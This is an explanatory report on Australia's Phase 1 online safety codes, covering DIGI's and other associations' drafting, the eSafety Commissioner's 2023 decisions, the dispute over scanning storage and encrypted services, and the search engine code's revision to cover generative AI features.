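# DIGI and Australia's Phase 1 online safety codes, including the search engine code on generative AI

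## How industry associations came to write the codes, 2021 to 2022

Australia's Phase 1 online safety codes are enforceable rules about what internet companies must do about the worst material on their services, such as child sexual exploitation material and pro-terror material. Industry associations drafted eight codes, one for each section of the online industry set out in the Online Safety Act 2021. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, then decided under the Act whether each code was good enough to register, and registration gave it legal force. In 2023 the Commissioner registered five codes, refused two, and delayed a decision on the search engine code until its drafters had rewritten it to deal with generative AI.

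The name "eSafety" covers both the Commissioner and the office that supports her. According to its submission to a Senate committee, *Inquiry into the Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety Code* (2025), Parliament set up the office in 2015 to look after children online, extended its work to all Australians in 2017, gave it duties over terrorist and extremely violent content in 2019, and expanded its powers again in the 2021 Act. The Minister for Communications appoints the Commissioner, who is independent. Julie Inman Grant held the post throughout the drafting of the codes.

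The Digital Industry Group Inc. (DIGI) is an Australian association of large online platforms. It was one of six associations that formed a steering group to produce the codes. eSafety's *Background to the Unlawful Material Codes* lists the other five as the Australian Mobile Telecommunications Association (AMTA), Communications Alliance (since renamed the Australian Telecommunications Alliance), BSA – The Software Alliance, the Consumer Electronics Suppliers' Association, and the Interactive Games and Entertainment Association. Together the six represented phone networks, software firms, electronics makers and games companies as well as platforms.

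eSafety defends letting the industry write its own rules. It argues that companies understand their own systems, so the public can take the codes as measures that the industry itself considers proportionate and feasible. But companies that draft their own obligations can make them too lenient, so Parliament gave the regulator the power to reject the codes, and to write the rules herself if the industry's effort fell short.

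### The material

Parliament took its definitions of class 1 and class 2 material from the National Classification Scheme, the arrangement between the federal, state and territory governments for rating films, publications and computer games. Under the Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2021), class 1 material is anything the Classification Board has refused classification ("RC"), or would be likely to refuse. Class 2 material is anything the Board has put, or would be likely to put, in the adult categories below RC: X 18+ and R 18+ for films, R 18+ for games, and two "restricted" categories for publications.

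Most of what people post online is not a film, a publication or a game. The test for such material is how the Board would probably rate it if it applied the approach it uses for films. A company applying the definition is therefore usually predicting a rating that the Board has not given. The Commissioner may ask the Board for advice on a particular item, but she may also consider other matters.

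The Act has only these two classes, but the codes divide class 1 into three. Class 1A covers child sexual exploitation material, pro-terror material, and extreme crime and violence. Class 1B covers other crime and violence, and drug-related material, that the Board would refuse to classify. Class 1C covers online pornography. Phase 1 deals only with 1A and 1B. Class 1C went into a second phase along with class 2, so the phases do not quite match the Act's classes.

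eSafety gives two reasons for the split, which it says it agreed with the industry. One was to deal first with the risks from the most harmful material. The other was that content unsuitable for children needs a different approach: adults may lawfully see much of it, so the task is mostly to keep children away from it, whereas a service should be trying to get rid of child abuse material altogether.

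### The procedure

The formal process normally starts with a notice under section 141 of the Act, in which the Commissioner asks an association representing a section of the industry to develop a code on specified matters. The Commissioner must allow at least 120 days. An association can also draft a code without being asked, but the Commissioner's main route to writing a standard starts with a notice.

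The association then drafts the code. Before submitting it, the association must publish the draft, give the public and companies in that section of the industry at least 30 days to comment, and consider their comments. It must also consult the Commissioner.

Section 140 sets the test for registration. The Commissioner must be satisfied that the association is representative and has consulted properly, and that the code "provides appropriate community safeguards" on any matter of substantial relevance to the community. The code need only deal with other matters "in an appropriate manner". The later disputes were almost entirely about the safeguards test, which leaves a great deal to judgment. eSafety reads it as covering emerging harms as well as current ones, judged at the time the Commissioner considers the code. Under the Act, she "may" register a code that meets the test, but she does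 not have to.

The Commissioner cannot draft or amend a code. If one paragraph of a draft is weak, she can ask the association to fix it or refuse to register the code. Once a code is registered, the association cannot vary it either. It has to submit a replacement, which can skip consultation if the changes are minor.

Section 145 allows the eSafety Commissioner to determine an industry standard if an association does not produce an adequate code. She can do so if she requested a code and the association did not deliver one, if the draft lacks appropriate safeguards, or if she refused to register it. She can also do so if a code has been registered for at least 180 days, she finds it deficient, and the association has not adequately fixed it after a written request. In every case she must be satisfied that a standard is necessary or convenient, and must publish a draft for at least 30 days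 of comment. A standard overrides a code wherever the two conflict.

A member of the public who thinks a registered code is too weak or too intrusive has fewer ways to challenge it than an industry association has when the Commissioner refuses its code. The association that developed a refused code can appeal to a tribunal, now the Administrative Review Tribunal, but nobody else can, and nobody can appeal to the tribunal against a decision to register. Parliament can disallow a standard, but eSafety points out that a code is not legislation. eSafety also names the Federal Court and the Commonwealth Ombudsman as reviewers of its decisions in general.

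Codes were also enforced less directly than standards under the Act as Parliament passed it in 2021. If a company broke a registered code, the Commissioner could issue a formal warning or direct it in writing to comply. The company faced a civil penalty, of up to 500 penalty units, only if it disobeyed the direction, whereas breaching a standard carried the same penalty immediately. The Commissioner could also use infringement notices, enforceable undertakings and injunctions. She could ask the Federal Court to shut down a social media, messaging, website or internet access service after two or more contraventions in a year, if its continued operation posed a significant risk to community safety. This power did not cover search engines.

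The dollar value of a penalty unit rises from time to time, so any dollar figure needs a date. In early 2023 the Australian Government's *Digital industry held to account for kids' safety online* put the maximum at A$687,500 for every day of non-compliance. That figure applied to companies that ignored eSafety's transparency notices, a separate tool under the same Act, so it is only a rough guide to the fines for breaking a code at the time. By September 2025 the maximum for breaking a code was A$9.9 million, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content* (2025). Five hundred penalty units could not plausibly be worth that much, so the ceiling itself had risen in between.

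### The drafting

In section 137 of the Act, Parliament stated its intention that the Commissioner make reasonable efforts to have, for each section of the industry, either a registered code within six months of commencement or a standard within twelve. The Act commenced on 23 January 2022, so the target dates were 23 July 2022 and 23 January 2023. There was no penalty for missing them, and neither was met.

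Work on the codes began before the Act was in force. *Australians encouraged to comment on draft industry codes* (eSafety, 2022) dates eSafety's work with the industry to July 2021. In September 2021 eSafety published a position paper with 11 policy positions on the substance, design, development and administration of the codes. It wanted an "outcomes-based" model, meaning rules built around results to achieve, and codes that addressed access to harmful material, exposure to it and its distribution. eSafety did not write the codes, but it had a good deal of influence over what the associations wrote. The Act did not require a position paper, but eSafety's *Development of new industry codes to better protect Australians online* called it a blueprint. When the drafts came out a year later, the notice in Consumers' Federation of Australia's *Have your say* acknowledged that eSafety's input,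 as reflected in the paper, had informed them.

On 11 April 2022 eSafety issued the formal notices to the six associations, with a due date of 9 September. It sent detailed feedback on an existing industry draft at about the same time. In eSafety's accompanying release, *Industry codes to protect Australians from online harms a key step*, Inman Grant said that she wanted the industry to succeed, but that she could impose standards if it did not produce appropriate codes in time.

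The six-month aim was already out of reach. The minimum 120 days from 11 April ended on 9 August, more than two weeks after Parliament's date, even without time for assessment. Then on 23 June eSafety varied the notices and moved the deadline to 18 November, according to its *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety*. Those ten extra weeks left about two months between the arrival of the codes and the twelve-month mark. In that time, the Commissioner would have had to assess eight codes and, for any she refused, draft a standard, consult on it for 30 days and make it.

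The associations released their drafts on 1 September 2022 and took comments until 2 October, according to AMTA's *New online safety industry codes* (2022). This was barely more than the legal minimum, and the package was long. iTnews' *Online industry safety code drafts go public* called the codes complex and described one document of head terms followed by eight codes. The head terms contain the definitions and general rules that all the codes share. Each code is a schedule to the head terms and sets out the obligations for one section of the industry. A company reads the head terms together with the schedule for its service.

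Section 135 of the Act defines the eight industry sections, which together cover most of the services and equipment people use to access online content.

| Section of the industry | What it takes in | Connection with Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Social media services | Social networks | Service provided to end-users in Australia |
| Relevant electronic services | Email, messaging, dating services, online games with chat | Service provided to end-users in Australia |
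| Designated internet services | Most websites and apps, online file storage | Service provided to end-users in Australia |
| Internet search engine services | Search engines | Service provided to end-users in Australia |
| App distribution services | App stores | Service provided to end-users in Australia |
| Hosting services | Companies that host online material | Material hosted in Australia |
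| Internet carriage services | Internet service providers | Service provided to customers in Australia |
| Equipment | Makers, suppliers, maintainers and installers of devices used to get online | Equipment for use by end-users in Australia |

Not every association was responsible for every code. The Commissioner addressed the letter with her first assessment of the social media draft, eSafety's *Invitation to respond and/or submit amended draft code* (2023), to two of them, Communications Alliance and DIGI. eSafety sent its letter of the same title on designated internet services to the heads of all six, which makes sense because that category covers almost any company with a website. Equipment seems to have been a less natural fit for DIGI, since eSafety added DIGI to the second-phase equipment notice only in July 2024, after the industry asked it to.

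A company's duties under the codes depended on its place in this chain. iTnews reported that the drafts would require social media and messaging services that became aware of class 1A and 1B material to remove it and notify others of it. Search engines would have to rank such material lower and delete links when the regulator asked. Makers, sellers and repairers of phones, televisions and computers would have lighter duties, such as offering filters, explaining how to use them and telling customers how to contact eSafety.

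Obligations can also vary within a single schedule, according to the risk a service poses. Industry members told eSafety, for example, that under the second-phase codes, search engines, social media services and app stores must use effective age checks if they assess their own risk as high. This spares low-risk services a burden that may be unnecessary, but it also makes the requirement depend heavily on how honestly companies assess themselves.

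Critics of the 2022 drafts objected to the process as well as the content. In *Submission*, written for the advocacy group Digital Rights Watch, Samantha Floreani (2022) said that Australia's approach to regulating the internet had caused much confusion, and noted that not all the "harmful" material it covers is unlawful. Her point applies most clearly to class 2 material, which the associations had put off to the second phase. In *A Safer, More Centralised Australian Internet*, the internet engineer Mark Nottingham (2022) objected that the drafts would make the Australian internet more centralised. He credited Inman Grant with using her powers with nuance so far, but was more concerned about whether the Act placed enough checks on whoever held her office. The gap in the appeal rights partly supports that concern.

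On 18 November 2022, the last day of the extended deadline, the six associations asked the Commissioner to register the head terms and all eight codes. They also sent her a log of the submissions and their response to the consultation, and published both at the time. The public could not read the codes themselves until 22 February 2023.

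## The Commissioner registers five codes and refuses two, 2023

On 9 February 2023 Inman Grant wrote to the associations about their drafts. eSafety announced her preliminary view that the drafts were unlikely to provide the safeguards the Act requires. The associations had until 9 March to respond or submit improved drafts, and she intended to write a standard to replace any code she refused. Brandon How reported in *Industry makes last attempt at online safety codes* that she told a Senate hearing eSafety had raised the issues "many times, so none of them are new".

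### The February letters

One of eSafety's objections was that the drafts applied to "Australian end-users", defined as people ordinarily resident in Australia, whereas the Act covers services provided to end-users in Australia. Read literally, the codes would not cover a tourist in Sydney. According to InnovationAus' *Industry releases draft online safety codes, reveals eSafety concerns*, eSafety raised this objection to every draft except the one on hosting. The wording alone was enough to prevent registration, but it was easy to fix.

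The other objections came under the safeguards test in section 140. eSafety judged each draft against a list of numbered "matters", which were objectives for the code to achieve. The table shows where it thought three of the drafts fell short.

| Matter | Objective | Social media | Relevant electronic services | Designated internet services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect class 1A material and prevent access to it, its distribution and its storage | Inadequate | Inadequate | Inadequate |
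| 2 | Limit access to class 1B material and its distribution | – | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| 4 | Limit the hosting of both kinds in Australia | Inadequate | – | Inadequate |
| 5 | Cooperate with other companies on removing material | – | – | Inadequate |
| 6 | Communicate and cooperate with eSafety | – | Inadequate | – |
| 11 | Report on compliance | Inadequate | Inadequate | Inadequate |

On matter 11, eSafety objected to how long companies had to report on their compliance. Many companies had to report only when eSafety asked, and then had six months to do it. With the other grace periods in the drafts, this meant that eSafety would not see a report from them until at least 18 months after registration. eSafety wanted the six months cut to two.

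Matter 1 was much harder to settle, and the argument depends on a distinction between known and new material. Known material is an image or video that a recognised organisation has examined and verified as, for example, child sexual abuse. The organisation gives the file a "hash", a kind of digital fingerprint. In hash matching, a company compares the hashes of files on its service with a list of hashes of verified material. This finds copies of known files without anyone looking through what users have stored. New, or "first-generation", material is not on any list, so companies need other tools to find it. According to eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) on designated internet services, many of the automated tools for this had not yet been effectively tested and deployed at scale.

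The social media draft, which DIGI wrote with Communications Alliance, needed the least work of the three. It required only "very large" services in Tier 1, the riskiest category, to look for known pro-terror material. eSafety wanted all Tier 1 services to do so, and to invest in finding new material as well as known material. It pointed out that Snap, TikTok and Yubo, which might not count as "very large", had already endorsed voluntary international principles that included combating new child abuse material.

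The draft on relevant electronic services had wider gaps. Only very large Tier 1 services had to look for known child abuse or pro-terror material. Encrypted services and what the draft called "closed communication" services did not, and they did not have to enforce their own rules against such material either. eSafety wanted all of these services to detect and remove known material, but it allowed encrypted ones more flexibility. For known child abuse material, an ordinary Tier 1 service would need systems, processes *and* technologies, while an encrypted one would need systems, processes *and/or* technologies. eSafety accepted that encryption limits which technologies a service can use and thought providers could comply by other means, but it gave few examples of how a fully encrypted service might do so.

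The main gap in the draft code for designated internet services was that it did not require online storage services to look for known child abuse material. The associations gave users' privacy as the reason. eSafety disagreed, arguing that offenders commonly use storage sites to spread this material, that some popular services already looked for it, and that the children in the images also have a right to privacy, which is violated again each time the images are shared. It also noticed that a company could comply with one of the measures on class 1B material by publishing a policy and never acting on it.

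eSafety objected to the shared head terms as well. One clause stated that no code required a company to make encryption "or other information security measures" less effective. eSafety thought the second part was so broad that companies could use it to escape many of their commitments. Several other clauses excused companies from any conduct that would violate other laws. This sounds reasonable, since a safety code should not force a company to break the law. The trouble was that the exclusion was a blanket one, so a company might decide that a measure was legally doubtful and simply stop there. eSafety wanted companies to come to it with a specific conflict when one arose, and to look for another way of meeting the measure.

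eSafety also worried that companies would underestimate their own risk, because the drafts listed risk factors without specifying how much weight each one should have. For designated internet services, the factors did not even include the age of the people actually using the service.

### The March redrafts

The associations published the drafts and the letters in late February. InnovationAus reported that Greens Senator David Shoebridge had been pressing for the drafts' release and had called the industry's refusal to publish them an "embarrassing irony". eSafety then extended the deadline to 31 March, and the associations took public comments until 23 March.

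They conceded the simpler points. How reported that they redefined "Australian end-user" to mean someone located in Australia, and cut the time for compliance reports to two months in all eight codes. They also strengthened the social media code's commitments on detecting pro-terror material and investing in ways to disrupt both kinds of material. They removed the phrase about "other information security measures" from the head terms. They kept one of the legal exclusions in some form, so a company would not breach a code merely by doing what another Australian law required.

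For storage and messaging services, the associations responded to eSafety's demands by introducing a new concept, whether a provider is *capable* of reviewing or removing material. They noted in the redrafts that a provider cannot always see enough of its users' activity to know whether they have broken its rules, for example where a service is end-to-end encrypted, and that the law sometimes forbids a provider to detect the material. Encrypted messaging services would have to invest in ways to deter people from sharing child abuse and pro-terror material. But the associations specified in notes to some measures that those measures did not require "client-side scanning", the checking of content on a user's device before the service encrypts it.

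The redrafts were even more favourable to phone and internet companies that carry messages, excluding them from three of the messaging measures. The Internet Association of Australia, which mostly represents smaller internet providers, welcomed the exclusion in its submission, *Revised Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry, Phase 1* (2023).

### The decisions

The Commissioner made her decisions on 31 May 2023, and eSafety announced them the next day.

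| Code | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Social media services | Registered | In force from 16 December 2023 |
| Internet carriage services | Registered | In force from 16 December 2023 |
| Equipment | Registered | In force from 16 December 2023 |
| App distribution services | Registered | In force from 16 December 2023 |
| Hosting services | Registered | In force from 16 December 2023 |
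| Designated internet services | Refused | eSafety began work on a standard |
| Relevant electronic services | Refused | eSafety began work on a standard |
| Internet search engine services | Reserved | The associations had four weeks to revise it to cover generative AI |

The Commissioner registered the five codes on 16 June. iTnews' *eSafety rejects two sectors' commitments to reduce illegal and harmful content* put the maximum daily penalty for breaking them at A$687,500 for each offence. This matched the maximum daily penalty for ignoring eSafety's transparency notices.

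The social media code is the most demanding of the five. According to eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) on that code, Tier 1 services must look for known child sexual abuse material and known pro-terror material, which settled the main objection from February. Tier 1 and Tier 2 services must remove child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material within 24 hours of identifying it, and act against the accounts that spread it. A service is normally in Tier 1 if it has more than 3 million users in Australia and 30 million worldwide, is meant for general socialising, and lets people share material in every format and browse each other's connections. No single criterion decides the tier, so a company could still rate itself too low. eSafety accepted this risk because a service that falls between two tiers must take the higher one, and because eSafety can ask Tier 2 services to explain their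 assessments.

The other four codes impose much lighter duties. Internet providers mainly have to tell customers about filters around the time of sale. They must also notify the hosting company if they become aware of alleged class 1A material, and join a protocol for blocking such material in a crisis if eSafety asks them to. The Internet Association of Australia worried that eSafety might ask small providers to join too, since the code did not rule this out. The association also wrote that the Commissioner had wanted internet providers to invest in filtering technology, or at least monitor its development, and that the redraft left this out. eSafety did not list such a duty when it registered the code, so it seems to have accepted the omission.

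Under the equipment code, sellers of phones, computers and games consoles must give customers information on using them safely. eSafety also highlighted that operating system providers must use the most restrictive privacy and location settings by default on devices aimed at children.

App stores must have a system for reviewing every app before they publish it, to reduce the risk that people will use it to find, share or store class 1A material. According to eSafety, they must also have agreements that require outside developers to follow Australian content law. They must act on breaches involving class 1A material. DIGI was one of the three associations behind this code.

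The hosting code covers companies such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure when they host other companies' services in Australia. Their main duty is to have and enforce policies or contracts that require customers to obey Australian content law. They do not have to look for illegal material. eSafety thought this was appropriate because these companies supply infrastructure to businesses and have no direct relationship with the people who use the hosted services. A company that hosts its own social network or storage service comes under the rules for that service instead.

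### The refusals

eSafety refused the designated internet services code on three of the five matters it had raised in February: 1, 2 and 4. By then it accepted most of the structure. The code put ordinary shopping, news and information sites in the lowest tier, with no duties unless they added a feature that raised their risk. Pornography and "gore" sites were in the highest tier and had to look for known child sexual abuse material. All of eSafety's remaining objections concerned online storage.

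The most important problem was that the code still did not require storage services, such as iCloud, Google Drive and OneDrive, to detect and remove known child sexual abuse and pro-terror material. eSafety explained that people distribute files through these services by sharing their log-in details. It cited research showing that distributors of child abuse images used image hosts and online storage sites more than other kinds of website. The associations had told eSafety that they could not agree to its approach "due to privacy concerns and key differences in service offerings". eSafety replied that detection tools often rely on hash matching and do not review the content itself, that there were options for smaller companies, and that some of the main storage services already used such tools. If so, a requirement would mostly affect the services that had chosen not to use them.

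The second objection was that storage services did not have to invest in disrupting and deterring abuse material, including new material. eSafety thought this was particularly serious for services that also did not have to look for known material.

The third concerned the capability test that the associations had added in March. Under it, a storage service that considered itself incapable of reviewing what users reported did not have to enforce its own rules. eSafety agreed that some providers cannot tell for certain what is in their customers' files. But it feared that companies would judge their capability by how their systems already worked, and make no effort to change them even where they could. It also pointed out that a company that cannot open a file can still make enquiries or warn the user. This seems right, since a company with good reason not to remove a file it cannot see still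 has little reason to ignore a complaint about it.

Inman Grant's public objection to the relevant electronic services code was narrower than the February letter. In eSafety's announcement of the decision, she said the code still did not require email services and some partially encrypted messaging services to detect and flag known child sexual abuse material, although there were steps they could take. She called these and other basic requirements "non-negotiable". She did not mention fully end-to-end encrypted messaging, which suggests that the main problem was services whose operators can see at least some of what passes through them.

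She also said that reports to eSafety of child sexual exploitation and abuse material had risen 285 per cent in the first three months of 2023 compared with a year earlier, though people may simply have become more likely to report it.

### The dispute over detection

The industry's public response was mild. Communications Alliance (2023) welcomed the five registrations and argued that the other two codes would also have been "worthy of registration", because they could have improved safety across a very broad range of services and companies of all sizes. It said it would now focus on getting practical and balanced standards.

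DIGI had helped to write both of the refused codes. During the drafting, it and the other five associations spoke publicly through a single spokesperson, who promised to keep working closely with eSafety. In its submission to the review of the Online Safety Act, DIGI later criticised the Act itself, calling its approach to defining sections of the industry "increasingly unworkable". The category of designated internet services, for example, includes grocery websites, blogs and encrypted cloud storage. eSafety agreed that the category was very broad and that different services should have different duties. But the category's breadth does not explain the refusal of the designated internet services code, because that code already had separate rules for storage services.

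Privacy was a more serious objection, and some of those who raised it had no part in drafting the codes. The Internet Association of Australia warned that proactive detection in online storage would have "grave consequences" for the privacy of everyone who used it. Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, concentrated on encryption in its *Submission on the Revised Draft Industry Codes, under the Online Safety Act* (2023). It argued that it is technically impossible to limit scanning of encrypted services to a few kinds of illegal material. It said the ability to scan creates a weakness that criminals or governments can exploit, and that authoritarian governments could cite Australia's example when they demand scanning for dissent. Access Now also wanted the associations to put "other information security measures" back into the head terms, so that the protection would keep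 up with new technology. eSafety had wanted to narrow that phrase because it could excuse too much.

Other advocacy groups agreed with the Commissioner. InnovationAus' *Online safety tsar rejects two industry codes* reported that Reset Australia, part of a coalition that had opposed letting the industry write the codes, welcomed the refusals and thought the two codes "left major gaps" in children's safety. International Justice Mission Australia also supported the refusals, according to Bushell-Embling's *eSafety's decision to reject online safety codes welcomed* (2023).

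eSafety developed its reply further when the same dispute arose over the standards that would replace the two codes. In iTnews' *eSafety lays out industry standards enforcing online message and file scans*, Inman Grant defended PhotoDNA, a widely used hash-matching tool. She put its false positive rate at 1 in 50 billion and said that it flags only known child sexual abuse images. In eSafety's *Statement on end-to-end encryption and draft industry standards*, the regulator maintained that companies could take a range of steps without building systematic weaknesses into end-to-end encryption.

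Accuracy is a good answer for email and ordinary cloud storage, where the provider can already read the files and innocent users have little to fear from a reliable match. It does not answer Access Now's objection about end-to-end encryption. The provider cannot read end-to-end encrypted files, so it would have to match them on the user's device, and Access Now objects to building that ability at all, however accurate it is.

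Inman Grant suggested that companies instead check the parts of a service that are not encrypted, as WhatsApp already did with profile pictures and group names. She suggested they could also block accounts with suspicious metadata, meaning information about messages other than their content. Neither measure breaks encryption, but Access Now had also objected to any duty to collect or analyse metadata. Some encrypted services deliberately collect very little of it, because a record of who contacted whom can be enough to expose a journalist's source.

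## The search engine code is rewritten for generative AI, 2023 to 2024

DIGI and Communications Alliance were jointly responsible for the search engine code. According to Information Age's *New search engine rules to tackle AI and child abuse*, DIGI's policy director, Jennifer Duxbury, led the drafting. The two associations sent eSafety four versions, on 18 November 2022 and 31 March, 6 July and 14 August 2023. They wrote the last two because Microsoft and Google had begun building generative AI into their search engines.

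### The February letter and the AI announcements

eSafety had few objections to the November draft. In its letter of 9 February 2023, eSafety objected to the phrase "Australian end-users", as it did in nearly all the drafts, and found the safeguards inadequate on two matters: preventing access to class 1A material, and reporting.

The draft committed search engines to "ongoing investments" in their algorithms, but it required companies, at a minimum, only to publish information about how they indexed web pages and to test their algorithms regularly. eSafety pointed out that a company could run the tests and then change nothing. On reporting, eSafety wanted companies to answer its requests faster, as it had with other drafts, and to provide more data, such as the number of reports they received about class 1A and 1B material.

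eSafety did not mention AI in the letter, although both of the big search companies had made announcements about it that week. On 6 February, Pichai (2023), in *An important next step on our AI journey*, announced that Google was opening Bard, an experimental chatbot, to a group of testers. The next day Microsoft (2023) launched a preview of a new Bing that could chat with users and generate content as well as search.

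eSafety can hardly have had time to assess the new Bing in two days. The associations had longer, since they did not submit their second version until 31 March, more than seven weeks after the launch. But Information Age reported that the code before the AI redraft covered only material that a search returned, and not material that a search engine could generate.

Google's main search engine followed on 10 May, when the company previewed its "search generative experience", which added an AI-written summary and a conversational mode to search. It opened to testers in the United States on 25 May, according to *3 new ways generative AI can help you search* (Esmaeilzadeh and Venkatachary, 2023). Within a week, the Commissioner had put off her decision on the code.

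### The reserved decision and the redrafts

When it announced the delay, eSafety called the draft "not fit for purpose". Inman Grant was worried that people would use AI search tools to make deepfake child sexual abuse material and terrorist propaganda. She could have refused the code and written a standard, as she did for messaging and storage services, but she said she wanted to give the search companies a chance to update the code. AI was the only reason eSafety gave for the delay, so the March draft had presumably settled the February objections.

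The associations spent about five weeks on the new version, although eSafety had allowed four, and revised the code again after more feedback. When the code took effect, Inman Grant said in eSafety's *Search engines will need to take steps to tackle child sexual abuse* that the original "would have been out of date before it commenced".

eSafety's documents differ slightly on the dates. In its *Summary of Reasons* on the search engine code, eSafety dates the reserved decision to 31 May, whereas eSafety's *Background to the Phase 1 industry codes* gives 1 June. The *Background* page dates the decision to register the code to 7 September 2023, but the *Summary* itself bears the date 8 September. The dates with legal effect are those on the register, where eSafety lists the code as registered on 12 September 2023 and in effect from 12 March 2024.

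DIGI welcomed the registration. In a Reuters story published by RNZ, *Australia to require AI-made child abuse material be removed from search results* (2023), a DIGI spokesperson said the drafters had worked hard to reflect recent developments in generative AI and had codified the industry's best practices. Duxbury told Information Age that an advantage of industry-led codes is that they can draw on the expertise of the companies developing the technology. This is true in principle, but it did not help much here, because the drafts left out AI-generated material until the regulator asked for it, even though at least one of the companies putting AI into search belonged to an association that was drafting the code. RNZ's version of the story names Google as a member of DIGI, and the version in Lincoln Daily News names Microsoft too.

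eSafety later told a Senate committee much the same. In its 2025 submission, eSafety cited AI in search as an example of a harm that had emerged since the Act commenced. It said that the initial drafts did not cover such harms and that the industry addressed them only after the Commissioner raised concerns. This is accurate about the drafts, but it leaves out that eSafety had not raised AI in its own detailed criticism of the first one. By eSafety's published account, it asked for changes on AI at the end of May, nearly four months after Microsoft's launch. Inman Grant was more even-handed in 2023. In eSafety's *Search engine code gets green light with new AI protections*, she said that the growth of generative AI had "caught the whole world off guard to a certain degree". It seems fair to say that both sides missed the problem in February, and that eSafety was the first to insist on fixing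 it.

### What the code requires of AI features

Much of the rewriting is in the definitions. The final text, eSafety's *Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety Code* (2023), defines "search results" as results "whether generated by artificial intelligence or otherwise". They include links, thumbnails, maps, and longer answers and summaries, and a note adds that these can include AI-generated images and video. "Models" include large language models and "multimodal" models, which handle images or sound as well as text. A note to the definition of "material" confirms that it includes AI-generated material.

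That last note probably changed little, because the Act's definition of class 1 material already covered deepfakes, as eSafety explained when it registered the code. The wide definition of search results matters more, because it applies the code's duties on search results to AI-written answers as well as to lists of links.

The search engine code treats all search engines as equally risky, whereas the social media code sorts services into tiers. A search company therefore cannot reduce its duties by underestimating its own risk. Clause 5 still required each provider to review, as soon as reasonably practical after the code took effect, the risk that people in Australia would find class 1A or 1B material in its search results.

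The review had to focus on features the company had added since 9 March 2023 that increased the risk. The code does not explain this date, which was also the original deadline for replying to the February letter. Microsoft had launched the Bing preview a month earlier, but it still had to consider its chatbot because the review covered search results in general and had to take into account the purpose of any AI features.

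Companies must also consider whether people could use these features to generate class 1A or 1B material, and which datasets they used to train the features, since what a model can generate depends partly on its training data. The code requires companies to take "appropriate steps" to reduce the risks to users, but it does not require them to publish their datasets or remove anything from them.

The code then lists 17 measures, all but one of them compulsory. These are the main ones that bear on AI:

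| Measure | What a search engine must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Test its algorithms and models, adjust them where appropriate, and use safeguards to keep class 1A material out of results. Work on reducing the risks from AI-generated material, and research tools that help people spot deepfakes |
| 2(b) | Take appropriate steps to ensure that AI features do not return child sexual abuse material |
| 4 | Review the risk before introducing a feature that significantly increases it, and take reasonable steps to reduce any added risk |
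| 5 | Use safeguards to reduce the risk of class 1B material in longer answers and summaries |
| 8 | Update eSafety on significant changes that affect the risk |
| 9(c) | Make clear, where relevant, when a user is interacting with AI |
| 16(f) | Explain, where relevant, how its AI features protect users from class 1A and 1B material |
| 17 | Report to eSafety on its compliance when asked |

Measures 1 and 5 give the same four examples of safeguards. A company can tune a model, which means training it further to change its behaviour. It can use classifiers, which are programs that recognise prohibited content, or adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model produce such content. It can also use "meta prompts", which are standing instructions that the model receives with whatever the user types. A company may choose other appropriate safeguards.

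Measure 1 also deals with eSafety's complaint about the November draft. As well as testing, a company must now adjust its algorithms after the tests where appropriate, and keep improving its systems.

eSafety got only part of what it wanted on reporting. Companies now have two months to respond to a request, and their reports must include the number of complaints about their compliance with the code. They do not have to state how many reports they received about class 1A and 1B material, only the volume of child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material that they flagged and responded to. The first report is still not due until at least 12 months after the code takes effect, or 18 months after registration, a delay eSafety had complained about in February 2023. The earliest possible date for a report on AI search was therefore March 2025.

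Measure 8 does not fill that gap very well, because a company does not have to tell eSafety before it launches a feature that makes its service riskier. The company must give eSafety an update within 42 days of a written request and include the change in its compliance report. eSafety therefore has to notice the feature and ask about it, or wait for the report.

### Where search ends

The code covers AI features "integrated within the search functionality and the user interface" of a search engine. It does not cover standalone tools, which fall under whichever other code or standard best fits their purpose. It may also matter whether the feature's purpose is to produce search results. The four cases below apply this wording to common products. The answers are inferences from the text, not rulings by eSafety.

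The code covers an AI summary that appears above the search results, because the summary answers a search query on the search page and the definition of search results expressly includes summaries.

It is less clear whether the code covers an image generator built into a search page. If a user types a request into the search box and the engine returns a newly made picture among the results, the code almost certainly applies, since search results can include AI-generated images. If the generator sits behind a separate button and never consults the web index, the company could argue that it is part of the page but not "integrated into the search functionality", as clause 5 requires. Clause 5 also refers to AI features that people might use to generate class 1 material, so the drafters clearly had generators in mind. This weakens the company's argument but doesn't settle the question.

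The code does not normally cover a standalone chatbot that searches the web. It defines a search engine as a service with the "sole or primary purpose" of searching an index of the web, and searching is only one of the things such a chatbot does. A product that mainly answers questions from its own index could still be a search engine, whatever the company calls it. A company can therefore offer the same model in two places and have to follow the search engine code in only one of them. In March 2024 the difference was considerable, because the standard most likely to cover a separate chatbot did not take effect until December.

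The code excludes search tools that mainly search a website's own contents and return only what they find there. A shop that adds an AI assistant to its search box therefore probably stays outside the code. If the assistant also returned results from the wider web, the exclusion would no longer apply, but the shop would still not be a search engine, because its primary purpose is to sell things.

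### How strong the duties are

The word "appropriate" appears in most of the important measures. Measure 2(b), for example, requires search engines to take "appropriate steps" to ensure that AI features never return child sexual abuse material. The measure would be close to a ban if it required search engines to ensure this outright.

Under the shared head terms, eSafety's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2023), a measure is appropriate only if it is "demonstrably reasonable", and the company must be able to show that it is. The relevant considerations include the importance of the code's safety objectives, human rights such as privacy and free expression, and the company's size and capabilities. A company cannot skip a compulsory measure altogether on the grounds that doing so is reasonable. Placing the burden of proof on the company is better than leaving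 eSafety to prove that it did too little, but both sides may have to argue about what was reasonable for each product.

The head terms also state that the presence of class 1A or 1B material on a service does not in itself show a breach. If an AI search tool produced an illegal image, whether the company was in breach would depend on whether it had taken reasonable precautions. A company with good reasons for not complying fully at first would not be in breach if it could satisfy eSafety that it was working towards compliance by 12 September 2024, a year after registration.

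For ordinary search results, the specific duty to block child sexual abuse material covers only known material. For new images on the web, a search engine has only the general duty to make class 1A material harder to find. The drafters did not apply a similar limit to AI features. It would have made measure 2(b) almost useless, because a newly generated image cannot be on any list of known material. The code is therefore stricter about what a search engine's AI returns than about what its index contains, which makes sense because a company has much more control over its own model than over the web.

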